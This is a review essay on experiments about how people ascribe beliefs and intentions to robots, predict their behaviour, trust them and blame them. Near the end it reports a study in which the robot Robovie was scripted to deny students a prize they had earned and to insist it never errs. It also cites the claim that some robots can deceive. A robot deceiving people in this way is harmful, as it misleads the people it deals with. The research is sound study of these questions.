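Of the three overall ratings, only control differed significantly, and the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was about three times as large for lying and for being happy, which the students thought the robot controlled much less than the woman did. Thellman and colleagues report similar ratings of causes in 46 of 58 comparisons, although seven causes and eight behaviours make only 56. Most of the differences concerned goals and dispositions. The Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", which people may be reluctant to ascribe to a robot.

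The results and discussion sections of Thellman and colleagues' paper contradict each other on whether the students found the robot's bad behaviours more or less intentional than the woman's. The overall averages were 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. Half of the behaviours were good, and these averaged 5.40 for the woman and 5.00 for the robot. The bad half must therefore have averaged 2 × 4.14 − 5.40 = 2.88 for the woman and 2 × 4.16 − 5.00 = 3.32 for the robot. So the students rated the robot's bad behaviours as slightly more intentional, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see humanoids as more malevolent. Perhaps the students were just less sure that a robot can have an accident. That explanation fits the goal ratings for the cake and the glass better, as both are still near the bottom of the scale.

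The captions are a bigger problem for the main finding. Lying requires an intention to deceive, so "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" already implies that the robot has an intention, and "Ellis is happy" implies that it has a feeling. A student who rated the lie as intentional may have been showing that she knew what "lie" means. The captions for the burnt cake and the broken glass imply neither intentions nor feelings, so responses to them are better evidence of what people attribute to the robot themselves.

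Thellman and colleagues also conclude from the high agreement among the students that they were "highly confident" in their interpretations of the robot. For intention, the coefficient of agreement was 0.97 out of a possible 1. But this coefficient describes how reliable the average of all 43 ratings is, and in an average of 43 ratings most individual disagreements cancel out. If *r* is the coefficient for the group and *k* the number of people in it, the agreement between single raters is

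*r*₁ = *r*/(*k* − (*k* − 1)*r*)

This gives only about 0.4 for answers about the robot's intentions. For answers about its control over its actions, the group coefficient of 0.88 becomes about 0.15, so two students picked at random could easily have given quite different answers. Even perfect agreement would not show that the students were right, because they could all have made the same guess.

### Explanations without a caption

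Researchers can also let people explain a robot's behaviour in their own words and look for mental states in the wording. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle did this in 2019, using a theory of Malle's that distinguishes reasons from other causes. Someone who says the cart stopped because "it wanted to avoid the box" or "it thought the box was too close" is giving a desire or a belief as the cart's reason. "A fuse blew" gives a cause that has nothing to do with reasons. "It comes from a careful manufacturer" gives what Malle calls a causal history, meaning the background to a reason.

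An explanation can imply a belief without using a mental word. "She stopped because there was a box" explains a woman's behaviour only if she noticed the box, so anyone who offers this explanation assumes she believed the box was there. A questionnaire that asked people whether she had beliefs would be a clumsy way to detect this assumption. De Graaf and Malle found that people used the same kinds of explanation for robots' behaviour as for humans', including ones that imply beliefs and desires, though not equally often.

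The method is harder to apply to a machine as simple as the cart. An engineer would also say "It stopped because there was a box", meaning that the box reflected a pulse of infrared light and the brakes engaged. The speaker could be giving the cart's reason for stopping, with the belief left unspoken, or only the cause, and we can't tell which from the words alone. "It thought there was a box" is clearer evidence that the speaker means a reason, because she chose to add a mental verb.

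*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* offers some support for de Graaf and Malle's categories. Its participants' explanations mostly involved perceptions, desires and thoughts, which correspond fairly well to beliefs, desires and causal histories, though nobody has yet formalised the correspondence. Feelings may have been rare because people find it eerie when machines express them. Choices may have been rare partly because people often leave alternatives unsaid. According to one theory of explanation, explaining why a robot stopped always means explaining why it stopped instead of doing something else, even if the speaker doesn't say what. If so, more than two of the participants may have had an alternative in mind.

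### A slider between two descriptions

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, present their questionnaire, the InStance Test, which consists of 34 scenes with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each scene is a row of three photographs, and people weigh a mentalistic description of it against a mechanistic one by moving a slider between them. In one scene, described by Datteri (2026) in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, iCub is playing cards with a man and leans towards the man's cards while he is looking away. The two descriptions are "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment".

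The test scores each answer from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic). The 106 Italian speakers who took it averaged 40.73, so they leaned somewhat towards the mechanistic sentences. Averages for individual scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above. Answers to individual scenes tended towards the ends of the slider, so people usually chose one sentence over the other. One possible reason Marchesi and colleagues mention is that people have words for mindless things and words for minds but few for anything in between.

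Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards robots, partly because the average score was significantly above zero. That test is easy to pass, because no score can be negative and the average will be above zero if even a few people move the slider off zero. The high averages for particular scenes are better evidence.

The published scores make it fairly clear that those scenes tend to include a person. The 13 scenes where iCub is with at least one person average about 50, and the other 21 average about 35. Eight of the nine scenes with an average above 50 have a person in them. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between scenes with and without people, but they based this on an analysis of which scenes tend to get similar answers from the same participants, which can miss a difference in how high the scores are. The sentences also differ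 from scene to scene, and some of the most tempting mentalistic ones, such as the one about cheating, need a second person to make sense. So either the presence of people or the sentences could have raised the scores.

A score of 40.73 is also hard to interpret because we have nothing to compare it with. Marchesi and colleagues tried the test with a human in place of iCub, but people found it very strange to read about a human's motors and calibration. A robot without a face wouldn't work either, since many of the mentalistic sentences are about looking or being surprised, so nobody knows what the cart would score. The researchers intended the figure as a baseline for later experiments with iCub, which is a sensible use.

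The mechanistic sentences may not be free of mental content. In another scene, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. The choice is between "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" and "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri objects that to track something, a robot needs an internal representation that changes as the thing moves, and a representation of something is close to what philosophers mean by a mental state. A check that Marchesi and colleagues ran before the study somewhat supports his objection. They asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without telling them that the sentences were about a robot. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers then rewrote 15 of the pairs.

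Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, developed a successor to the test with the same format of three photographs and two descriptions, and found its structure reliable in two studies. A test needs to be reliable, meaning that it measures something consistently, but reliability doesn't establish what it measures. Researchers haven't settled on a single instrument. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for good questionnaires about the mental states people ascribe to humanoid robots, and kept only 11. Most of the questionnaires they found treat mental state attribution as one part of something broader.

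### Which machines and which mental states

Some patterns recur despite this variety of methods. In their 2022 review of 155 studies, Thellman and colleagues found that people ascribe mental states to robots more readily than to computers, and to humans more readily than to robots. How readily they do so also depends on characteristics of the observer, such as age and motivation, and on how the robot looks and behaves. The differences seem less clear when robots interact socially. The kitchen study doesn't fit the pattern very well, because its robot scored as high for intention as its human. This may be because the captions described both as doing and feeling the same things.

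A robot doesn't need to look human for people to describe it in mentalistic terms. Datteri describes a 2007 experiment in which Terada and colleagues explained Dennett's three stances to people and asked which one they preferred for a motorised wheelchair. More people preferred the intentional stance when the wheelchair reacted to what was going on than when it moved in a regular cycle. The cart stops when something appears in front of it, so it should attract mentalistic descriptions despite its looks. A cart that stopped every ten metres whatever was there would probably attract fewer.

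There is much less agreement about which mental states people ascribe to robots. Thellman and Ziemke compare several findings. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people credit robots with memory, planning and thought, but not with experiences such as fear, pain and pleasure. Sytsma and Machery (2010) found instead that people do not ascribe states that feel good or bad to robots, such as pain and anger, but do ascribe neutral experiences such as seeing red or smelling a banana. Buckwalter and Phelan (2013) found that the answers also depend on what the robot is for. "It didn't want to hit the box" is hard to place in either scheme, because a bystander might say it to describe the robot's plan and a listener might think the robot dreaded the impact.

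A brain-scanning study by Chaminade and colleagues (2012) reached a different conclusion. People played rock-paper-scissors against what they believed to be a human, a humanoid robot with a strategy, and a program that played at random. Two brain regions that researchers connect with thinking about other minds responded only when players believed their opponent was human. The researchers concluded that people don't take the intentional stance towards artificial opponents. Thellman and Ziemke reply that the experiment varied what players believed about their opponents, so it doesn't show how players explained a robot's moves. The game was also very simple, and players had little to gain from working out what their opponent wanted.

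### Wanting something and acting sensibly

Two people could get identical scores on the InStance Test, or any of the other questionnaires, and still expect different behaviour from the same robot. Suppose two porters both say that the cart doesn't want to hit things. The first expects it to do whatever a sensible creature with that want would do. The second has worked beside it for months, and thinks that when it wants to avoid something and believes that thing is there, all it ever does is brake. If somebody rolls a trolley towards the front of the parked cart, the first porter expects the cart to move out of the way, while the second correctly expects it to stay put.

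Datteri's main argument is that the intentional stance includes the assumption that a robot acts rationally, but the questionnaires measure only whether people attribute mental states to it. What people expect a robot to do depends on how they think its wants lead to its actions. A pedestrian may think that a self-driving car wants not to hurt her, but if she also thinks that only human beings act rationally, she may wait on the kerb rather than step into the road.

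The second porter is using what Datteri calls a law-like regularity. His own example is that if a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. This behaviour is sensible, but a person can use the rule to predict it without asking whether it is. The rule could also describe bad reasoning. Suppose a robot believes that if it is Friday, it is laundry day, and whenever it comes to believe that it is laundry day, it concludes that it must be Friday. This is a fallacy, since there may be other laundry days, but someone who knew that the robot reasoned this way could predict its mistakes.

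People can also do the reverse and expect sensible behaviour without ascribing any mental states. In 1991, the psychologist John Anderson proposed a method for this called rational analysis. An observer specifies a system's goal, its surroundings and the limits on its computing power, then works out the best behaviour and predicts that the system will behave that way. A thermostat can then have the goal of keeping a room within a range of temperatures without desiring anything. But an observer who used this method on the cart and forgot to list what it can't detect would wrongly expect it to brake earlier on the wet floor, just as someone might who thought it disliked collisions.

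If Datteri is right, mentalistic words are less of a problem than the expectation, which often comes with them, that the robot will act rationally. A porter can say that a robot cart "wants" something without being surprised by what it does. Datteri suspects that many ordinary people use mentalistic words but expect robots to run mechanically, because they know that robots are designed. He suggests calling this a mentalistic design stance, but it is only a hypothesis so far that people take it. He also notes that Dennett declined to define rationality, so two people who both expect a robot to be rational may disagree about what it will do.

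A method that psychologists devised for infants might help. Gergely and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a ball travelling along a curved path. For one group, an obstacle was in the way, so the curve was a sensible route. For the other, the obstacle was behind the ball, so the detour was pointless. The researchers then removed the obstacle. The infants who had seen the sensible detours were more surprised when the ball took the curved path again than when it went straight, even though the curved path was familiar. They seemed to expect the ball to take the shortest route available.

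Datteri asks whether researchers could adapt this for robots. They could show adults a robot steering round a box, take the box away and ask which way it will go next. Someone who expects the robot to go straight may be assuming that it is rational, but so might someone who thinks it follows a rule to turn if there is something ahead. The test would need an obstacle that no simple rule covers, such as a carton sliding off a shelf. Someone who is confident that the robot will somehow get out of the way is assuming that it is rational, unlike someone who asks what its sensors can detect.

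### What speakers believe

Thellman and colleagues write in their review that "many people might say that their robot lawnmower wants to avoid colliding with trees" but would not say that it has a mind or desires. There is some evidence for this. According to Thellman and Ziemke, Fussell and colleagues (2008) found that people who had described a robot's behaviour in mentalistic terms could still deny, when asked directly, that it had a mind. In a study by Fiala and colleagues (2014), people given the choice preferred to say that a robot had "identified" the location of a box rather than that it "knew" the location.

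People who deny that a robot has a mind when asked directly, or who switch to a better word when offered one, may still have meant what they first said about it. They have all heard that robots don't have minds, and may repeat this without consulting what they were thinking when the robot moved. They may also be afraid of looking naive. Datteri imagines someone who would like to choose the mentalistic sentence but worries that the experimenter will laugh. A person could sincerely make both the spontaneous remark and the considered denial within a minute, and neither is a reliable measure of belief.

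Datteri's earlier distinction between realists, reductionists, fictionalists and others, which he calls folk-ontological stances, helps explain how people could say the same sentence about a robot but mean different things. Suppose a man points at a small humanoid robot and says it believes there is an apple on the table. A realist would mean this literally. A robotics engineer might say it as a reductionist, because he knows that the robot's object detector has just output "apple". A man making up a story with a child might say it as a fictionalist, as one might say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. Datteri also lists eliminativists, who think the robot has no such belief. An eliminativist or an agnostic could still use the sentence as an instrumentalist, to predict what the robot will reach for.

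The same person can take different positions on different mental states. Someone might be convinced that a robot believes it is raining but have no idea whether it has opinions about the solar system. Datteri also applies the scheme to Heider and Simmel's film. Hardly any viewers can have believed that a triangle literally wanted something, and he thinks it unlikely that they had no beliefs about the matter. He finds a fictionalist interpretation plausible, in which the triangle is angry within the story. Which of these positions people take towards robots is largely unknown because few studies have investigated the question.

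The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer developed a fictionalist account of this kind for social robots, meaning robots built to deal with people, such as receptionists and companions. People know that such a robot is a machine, yet they greet it, answer its questions and thank it. Clark and Fischer propose that people treat the robot as a depiction of a social agent, as they do a hand puppet. A child who talks to a puppet crocodile knows that somebody has shaped cloth to represent a crocodile, and she talks to the crocodile it represents. If the crocodile says it is hungry, she may offer it a biscuit without believing that the cloth can eat.

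On this view, a visitor who says that the robot receptionist "wants to know your name" is describing a character and doesn't have a false belief about a machine. That would make a lot of talk about robots' mental states harmless. In *Social robots and the intentional stance*, Veit and Browning (2023) respond that Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance can help solve the puzzle. People can take the design stance towards the robot as an artefact and the intentional stance when they interact with it as an agent. Veit and Browning present this as a way of understanding robots as interactive depictions, so their proposal adds to Clark and Fischer's account more than it competes with it.

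The depiction account is most convincing for robots with a face, a name and a script, and less convincing for the cart, which nobody designed to represent anyone. The bystander who said that it didn't want to hit the box was explaining why a real cart had stopped, which a fictional character could not have caused. People also understand a puppet's limits, because they know what cloth can do, but they can know that a robot's wants are fictional and still be wrong about its abilities. A visitor may know that the robot receptionist's friendliness is part of an act, for example, and have no idea whether the machine can hear her from across the room.

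Thellman and Ziemke think that whether a person believes a robot's mental states are real makes no difference to how well she predicts its behaviour, and say they know of no evidence to the contrary. Datteri replies that the lack of evidence is a good reason to investigate. An engineer who says "it believes there's an apple" because of the detector's output has a particular part in mind, and will expect the robot to fail when that part fails. A realist who says the same thing may not know that the part exists. If someone puts a wax apple on the table, the engineer will expect it to fool the robot if it looks enough like an apple on camera, while the realist may expect the robot to notice the mistake when it picks the apple up.

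## Experiments on predicting and trusting robots

A robot fooled by a wax apple may detect its mistake when it picks the apple up, depending on what its hand can sense. A gripper that measures weight might reveal the difference, while one that only registers that it has closed on something won't. So anyone who wants to predict a robot's behavior from its beliefs has to know what it can perceive. Thellman and Ziemke (2021) name this difficulty in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* and argue that it is serious because many people who deal with robots don't understand how robots perceive things.

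People have much less trouble with one another. Most have similar eyes and ears, so they can usually guess what a colleague knows from where she was standing and which way she was facing. This method can fail with a robot, because its body may suggest senses it lacks. A porter who sees that the cart has a front may expect it to notice whatever is in front of it, including a clean glass door. People make more guesses of this kind about a robot with a face.

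### What Pepper can see

Pepper, the humanoid robot from the trick with the two cups, is 1.2 metres tall and has a head with two eyes. Its camera covers 54.4 degrees from side to side, while a person's view covers more than 180. At a distance *d*, the width of the strip that the camera covers is

*w* = 2*d* × tan(54.4°/2)

At a distance of one metre, this view is 1.03 metres wide, a little over half the length of a 1.8-metre table. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot with a similarly narrow view was tidying the middle of a table. Someone at one end asked it to pass a cup from the other end. The cup was outside the robot's view, but participants assumed the robot could see the cup and expected the robot to hand it over.

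In the newer experiment, 41 people wore headsets that added virtual markings to a real Pepper, and judged which objects on a table it could see. All four kinds of marking made their judgements more accurate. People were most accurate with a pair of blocks on the table at the edges of Pepper's view, though they took longer with it. Another marking made Pepper's eye sockets look deeper, so that the rims seemed to cut off its view to the sides. This requires the centre of the eyeball to sit almost as far behind the rim as the socket is wide, which a manufacturer could do in plastic. People's confidence was probably a poor guide to their accuracy, because it was generally high and didn't differ significantly between the designs, although accuracy did.

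This is direct evidence of error, but it doesn't show that mentalistic description caused the error. Someone who thinks "its camera covers the whole table" makes the same mistake as someone who thinks "it can see the cup". The first version may be easier to correct, since one can look up a camera's angle.

In *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people sort coloured squares by pressing a left or right key, next to a picture of a robot with a camera for a head. People tended to respond faster when the square was on the matching side from the robot's position, which suggests that they were taking its perspective without being told to. The effect depended on timing. Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot's head turn towards an object no more than 600 milliseconds before its arm moves, so that people connect the two. This is good advice if the head contains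 the sensor. But if a maker added a turning head to the cart, people would probably watch the head, even though the scanner near the floor still controlled the brakes.

### A ball behind a curtain

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested what 155 people expected the robot Pepper to know. In their videos, someone puts a ball into one of two containers in front of Pepper, draws a curtain between the robot and the containers, and moves the ball to the other container. The person then asks Pepper where the ball is, and Pepper answers by pointing. Just before Pepper points, viewers sometimes glance at the arm they expect it to use, and an eye tracker recorded these glances. An advantage of this method is that participants don't have to say whether robots have beliefs.

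With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 viewers who made a usable glance looked at the arm on the side where the ball had been, as if Pepper had missed the move. With a transparent shower curtain, 4 of 10 did. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people tend to assume a robot perceives much as they do. The blackout result fits this conclusion, but would also fit viewers who know that ordinary cameras can't see through thick cloth. The shower curtain result fits it poorly, since anyone who thought Pepper saw as humans do should have expected it to see the ball move. Ten glances are too few to rule out a moderate tendency in either direction.

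In a second experiment, the containers made distinctive noises behind the blackout curtain. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight viewers with usable glances expected Pepper to have heard where the ball went. If so, the viewers assumed it had the fairly advanced ability to connect the noise with a particular container and realise that this answered the question. But Thellman and Ziemke also report that all eight glances went to the left arm, which is where a robot that had heard nothing would point, according to their description of the set-up. One of these statements must be a mistake, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that people's assumptions are strongly human-centred.

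The viewers' predictions also can't be counted as mistakes, because there was no working robot to check them against. The researchers had staged Pepper's answers in the videos, and the robot couldn't see or hear anything. The predictions would have been wrong about a robot that could see through curtains, or one that couldn't recognise a sound.

The third experiment let viewers from the first keep watching and learn from Pepper's behavior. Pepper acted either as if it could see through the blackout curtain or as if it couldn't see through the transparent one. On the first trial, 6 of 23 predictions were correct, followed by 14 of 22, 19 of 26, 15 of 20 and 18 of 26 on the next four. Thellman and Ziemke describe people as gradually "tuning in" to the robot's abilities, but most of the improvement came after a single demonstration. Viewers may not have been reasoning about beliefs by then,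 either. One version of Pepper always pointed to where the ball was and the other to where it had been, and a viewer could learn either rule just as the experienced porter learned that the cart only ever brakes.

The last experiment tested whether telling people what a robot can perceive helps them predict what it will do. Some viewers read statements such as that the robot "CANNOT see through structures that are transparent to humans". They predicted correctly 24 times out of 38 (63 per cent), against 16 out of 36 (44 per cent) for viewers who had read nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may be of limited value. That conclusion is too pessimistic, because a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points worse to 41 points better, so the statements may have helped a great deal. They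 did help significantly when they told viewers that the robot could see through the blackout curtain. These results would be a poor reason for a hospital not to put up a sign saying that its carts can't detect glass.

### Adults who fail a children's test

The curtain experiments adapt the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children. In the best-known form, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child passes by saying that Sally will look in the basket, because she wrongly believes the marble is still there. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2020) put a robot in Sally's place and reported the result in their title, *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot*.

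These adults were more likely unsure what the robot could know than unable to follow the story. In *Theory of Robot Mind* (2019), most of 20 typically developing children aged five to seven could attribute a false belief to a robot and predict its action. Sally can't see through a wall, so there is only one right answer about her. But a robot that has left the room might still be receiving pictures from a camera on the ceiling. An adult who says the robot will go straight to the box fails the test as psychologists score it, but may be right.

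The same doubt affects the experiment with the two cups. In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) inferred that 19 per cent of viewers thought Pepper suspected a trick, but only from their prediction that it would find the ball even though a person had distracted it and moved the ball twice. Viewers who thought Pepper could see out of the corner of its eye would have made the same prediction without supposing that it knew anything about the person's intentions. They might also be warier of the robot in a later negotiation, simply because they thought it more capable.

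Viewers who predicted that Pepper would find the ball played the later game differently from other viewers, but when asked directly, they assessed its ability to reason about other minds no differently. Seeing Pepper find the ball changed viewers' direct assessments but not their play. A questionnaire alone would have missed the effect of viewers' predictions on how they treated the robot.

### Five weeks with a robot on the ward

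People who work beside a robot should have many chances to correct their mistakes about it. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants at a care centre where a robot patrolled the patients' rooms for five weeks. The robot raised an alarm if it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. Staff repeatedly filled in questionnaires about what the robot does and how it detects things, choosing one of five answers to each question and rating how sure they were.

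An introductory session raised participants' score from 0.13 to 0.42 out of 1 on questions about the features it covered. It also raised their confidence in answers about features that nobody had explained, from 0.16 to 0.41. Their score on those questions rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, a change that could easily be chance. Guessing would give a score of about 0.2.

Staff who had spent longer logged in to the robot's app were more confident about things they had had no chance to learn (a correlation of 0.30), but their answers about those things were worse (−0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot behaved in ways that didn't match people's intuitions, and that nothing corrected those intuitions. The correlations were calculated as if each questionnaire were independent, although the same people filled in several, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. It still suggests that familiarity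 with a robot can make people feel they understand it better when they don't.

One of the questions was how the robot detects a closed door. It classifies a door as closed when it finds no path into the room. A nurse who thinks the robot "saw the door was shut" will usually be right, but a bed in an open doorway could presumably also set off the alarm, which would puzzle the nurse.

Gebellí and colleagues didn't record whether staff thought of the robot as having beliefs, which is the main gap in the evidence on error. To find out whether mentalistic description causes mistakes, researchers would have to describe the same robot in two ways and count the wrong predictions that follow each description. Half the participants could hear the bystander's sentence about the cart and the other half the braking rule. All would then predict what the cart does in cases where the two descriptions give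 different answers, such as the wet floor and the trolley. Researchers could also compare people who think the cart's wants are real with people who don't. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, have begun to explore which of these positions people take.

### A car with a name

Experiments that do change how a robot is described have mostly measured trust. In framing experiments, researchers present the same robot in different ways to see whether people's judgements change. They may give it a name or a voice, or introduce it with a personal story, as Linda Onnasch and Eileen Roesler did. *Trust in robots* describes trust as an attitude that can develop into reliance on the machine. Neither is an error in itself, since it is sensible to trust a good machine and rely on it for what it does well.

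In a 2014 experiment, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator with a car that could drive itself. People trusted the car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice than when it didn't. These features didn't change how the car drove, so if the two groups expected different driving, at least one was wrong. The difference in trust doesn't show which. The features may have made people too trusting, or they may have reduced some people's exaggerated fear of self-driving cars. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what the car would do in particular situations and compare their answers with what it did.

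The treatment was also much broader than a description of the car in mental terms. A car can have a name and a pleasant voice without anyone saying that it wants or believes anything. The same applies to later work on appearance. Hu and colleagues cite several studies that found more trust in human-like robots, including a 2019 study of service robots by van Pinxteren and colleagues.

Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, reviews the evidence that ascribing beliefs and desires to robots makes people trust them, and finds it "quite thin". He relies partly on a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which found that a robot's characteristics, above all its performance, influenced trust most. People's own characteristics, including their attitudes, had only a small role. Hancock and colleagues cautioned that few studies had examined these human factors, so their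 small role may partly reflect a lack of research. The result is still reassuring, because people who judge a robot mainly by its performance can find out that its friendly name misled them, though they may do so only after relying on it.

Product names can mislead without mentioning a mind. "Autopilot", Tesla's name for a system that steers and brakes but needs the driver's constant attention, suggests competence rather than desire. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, published a survey of drivers' views of five such systems, identified only by name. More drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot" than with any other system. This survey comes closer to measuring error than a trust scale does, because drivers judged a particular act that the system's limits make dangerous. In December 2025 California's Department of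 Motor Vehicles found that Tesla's use of the name in its marketing had been misleading.

### A cookie and two dollars

People can also trust a robot less because they read intentions into it. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had a man or a small humanoid robot called Nao offer people a cookie. Both said they had been "having food with my friends" and had some left over. In half the cases, they also offered two dollars to anyone who ate one. Earlier work by Vonasch and colleagues had found that people suspect a hidden catch, or "phantom cost", when somebody is generous for no apparent reason, so the money might make the offer less attractive.

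Online, 466 Americans saw a picture of the scene. Another 224 people, mostly students, met the man or the robot at a university in New Zealand. The acceptance rates below follow from the statistical model that Lebrun and colleagues published.

| Who made the offer | Accepted the cookie | Accepted the cookie with $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, online | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, online | 53% | 40% |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
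| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |

The offer of money put people off in every case. Among people who met the robot, 7 out of 56 mentioned suspicions when it offered only a cookie, and 28 out of 60 did when it also offered money. This is hard to explain unless people thought somebody had a hidden motive.

It is less clear that participants suspected the robot itself. The title of the paper says that people "infer bad intentions", but online participants gave the robot with the money an average of 4.37 out of 7 for good intentions, which is above the middle of the scale, and 3.97 for hidden reasons, almost exactly in the middle. They rated the man worse on both. Someone who agrees that a robot has hidden reasons for offering two dollars may also be thinking of whoever put it there. At the university, that suspicion was correct, because the experimenter was sitting a few metres away with his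 back to the participants, controlling the robot from a laptop and pretending to be a student at work.

The in-person figures also leave out most of the people who encountered the robot. 388 people noticed the robot and walked on, compared with 17 for the man. Those who stopped for the robot may have been unusually willing to treat it as somebody to talk to, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such suspicions are among passers-by.

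### When a mistaken attribution is useful

Ascribing beliefs to a robot can also help people predict its behavior quickly and correctly. Before the first curtain appeared in Thellman and Ziemke's experiments, viewers watched Pepper answer questions about a ball placed in plain sight. In the first two experiments, 32 of the 34 usable glances on the second such trial went to the correct arm. Viewers knew nothing about Pepper's software, but they could assume that it had seen the ball and would point to it. They had already watched one similar trial, so some may just have expected a repeat. Even so, the assumption worked well until the curtain made it unclear what Pepper could see.

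Förster and Althoefer (2021), in *Attribution of autonomy and its role in robotic language acquisition*, describe a different benefit, this one for the robot. Parents often put a small child's feelings into words. When a child pushes away a spoon, a parent may say, "No, you don't want that." Psychologists call such remarks intent interpretations, and some think children learn words like "no" and "want" from them, because they hear the words while in the state they describe.

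To see whether a robot could learn in the same way, the researchers asked non-roboticists to teach a child-sized iCub called Deechee the names of shapes on some boxes, and to imagine that it was two years old. A program randomly gave each box a positive, negative or neutral value, and Deechee's face and movements changed to match, so it seemed to like some boxes and dislike others. Although their task was to teach shapes, the tutors responded by talking about what Deechee liked and wanted. Between sessions, software picked out the words the tutors had stressed and linked them to the robot's state at the time. As a result, Deechee's vocabulary came to include words for feelings and wants.

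A sceptic who refused to talk to Deechee about its feelings would have been a worse teacher. The tutors' remarks also had some basis. When one of them told Deechee that it didn't like a box, the program held a negative value for that box, and the robot's face displayed it. If the face had changed at random, the robot would have learned to say "like" and "want" at random too. The tutors were wrong only if they took the number for a feeling. The experiment shows that attributing feelings to Deechee helped with teaching, but it didn't test whether the tutors could predict what Deechee would do next.

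Förster and Althoefer acknowledge a risk that the philosopher and roboticist Matthias Scheutz has pointed out. People who think a robot has feelings for them may form a one-sided attachment, which could harm their relationships with other people. Such an attachment is unlikely to form in an hour spent teaching shapes, but it might form with a companion robot that somebody lives with for years.

### Several ways of reading a robot

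These experiments involve different kinds of guesswork. Viewers predicting where Pepper will point have to judge what it saw, students deciding about the cookie ask what somebody stands to gain, and Deechee's tutors read a face. Páez argues that no single theory will cover all of these. He prefers the neutral word "mindreading" to "the intentional stance" because he thinks, as Stich does, that people often read minds without assuming the other party is rational. For example, if Jones keeps doing something he knows is bad for him, we explain it by a desire that fits no rational pattern.

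A defender of the stance might answer that robots are a better case than Jones, since engineers design them to be rational. Páez replies that many robots now run on systems that picked up biases from the data they learned from, and that some can deceive. The point about learning is strong, because a network trained in grey corridors may steer a robot into a grey cabinet. Deception is a weaker example. Páez says that an account of rationality with an ethical component would exclude it, but Dennett's account has no such component, and a poker player who bluffs well is acting sensibly given her beliefs and desires.

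He proposes studying particular robots with particular users. Research on how people understand one another has found that their methods vary with their goals, stereotypes and the situation, so he sees no reason to expect one method for robots. The evidence on error partly supports him. A rule about what Pepper can see doesn't help a nurse whose robot infers closed doors from blocked paths, and rules about those two robots don't help a student decide whether to eat the cookie. But the perceptual belief problem arises whenever people predict a robot from what it knows, so some general advice is possible, such as finding out what the sensors can detect before guessing what the robot believes.

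Páez also warns designers against making robots easier to see as having minds. He fears that features such as a human-like face or a fluent explanation will make the real causes of a robot's decisions harder to discover. Someone who wants comfort from a companion robot may not care how it chooses its words, but the clinic that supplied it should care. He concludes that people will have to tolerate some opacity, and that how much depends on what the robot is for.

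The ward patrol robot's explanations suggest that the conflict is not always so sharp. Staff who pressed a button for more information about a closed-door alarm could read that the robot had "assumed the door was closed" because it had found no available path into the room. Anyone can understand the mentalistic word "assumed", and the rest of the sentence gives the mechanism, so a nurse who reads it knows to check whether a bed is blocking the doorway.

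## Experiments on blaming robots

Suppose a ward robot raises its alarm because a bed is blocking an open doorway, and the nurse who runs to check reaches another patient too late. She could blame the robot, the company that programmed it, or the colleague who left the bed there. Experiments suggest that people blame robots to some extent, and more if they think the robot knew what would happen. Wording alone can shift blame when a person has caused an accident, but the evidence that it does so for machines is much weaker.

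### The robot that kept the prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) gives the plan for these meetings, which includes a lesson about a bonsai tree, a compliment and some dry humour. The students then did a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for finding seven items in two minutes. Robovie told them that they had failed, however well they did. According to Time, it met objections with lines such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating.

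In interviews, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more than a vending machine. With only 40 students, the true figure could plausibly be from 50 to 78 per cent, and "some degree" could be very little.

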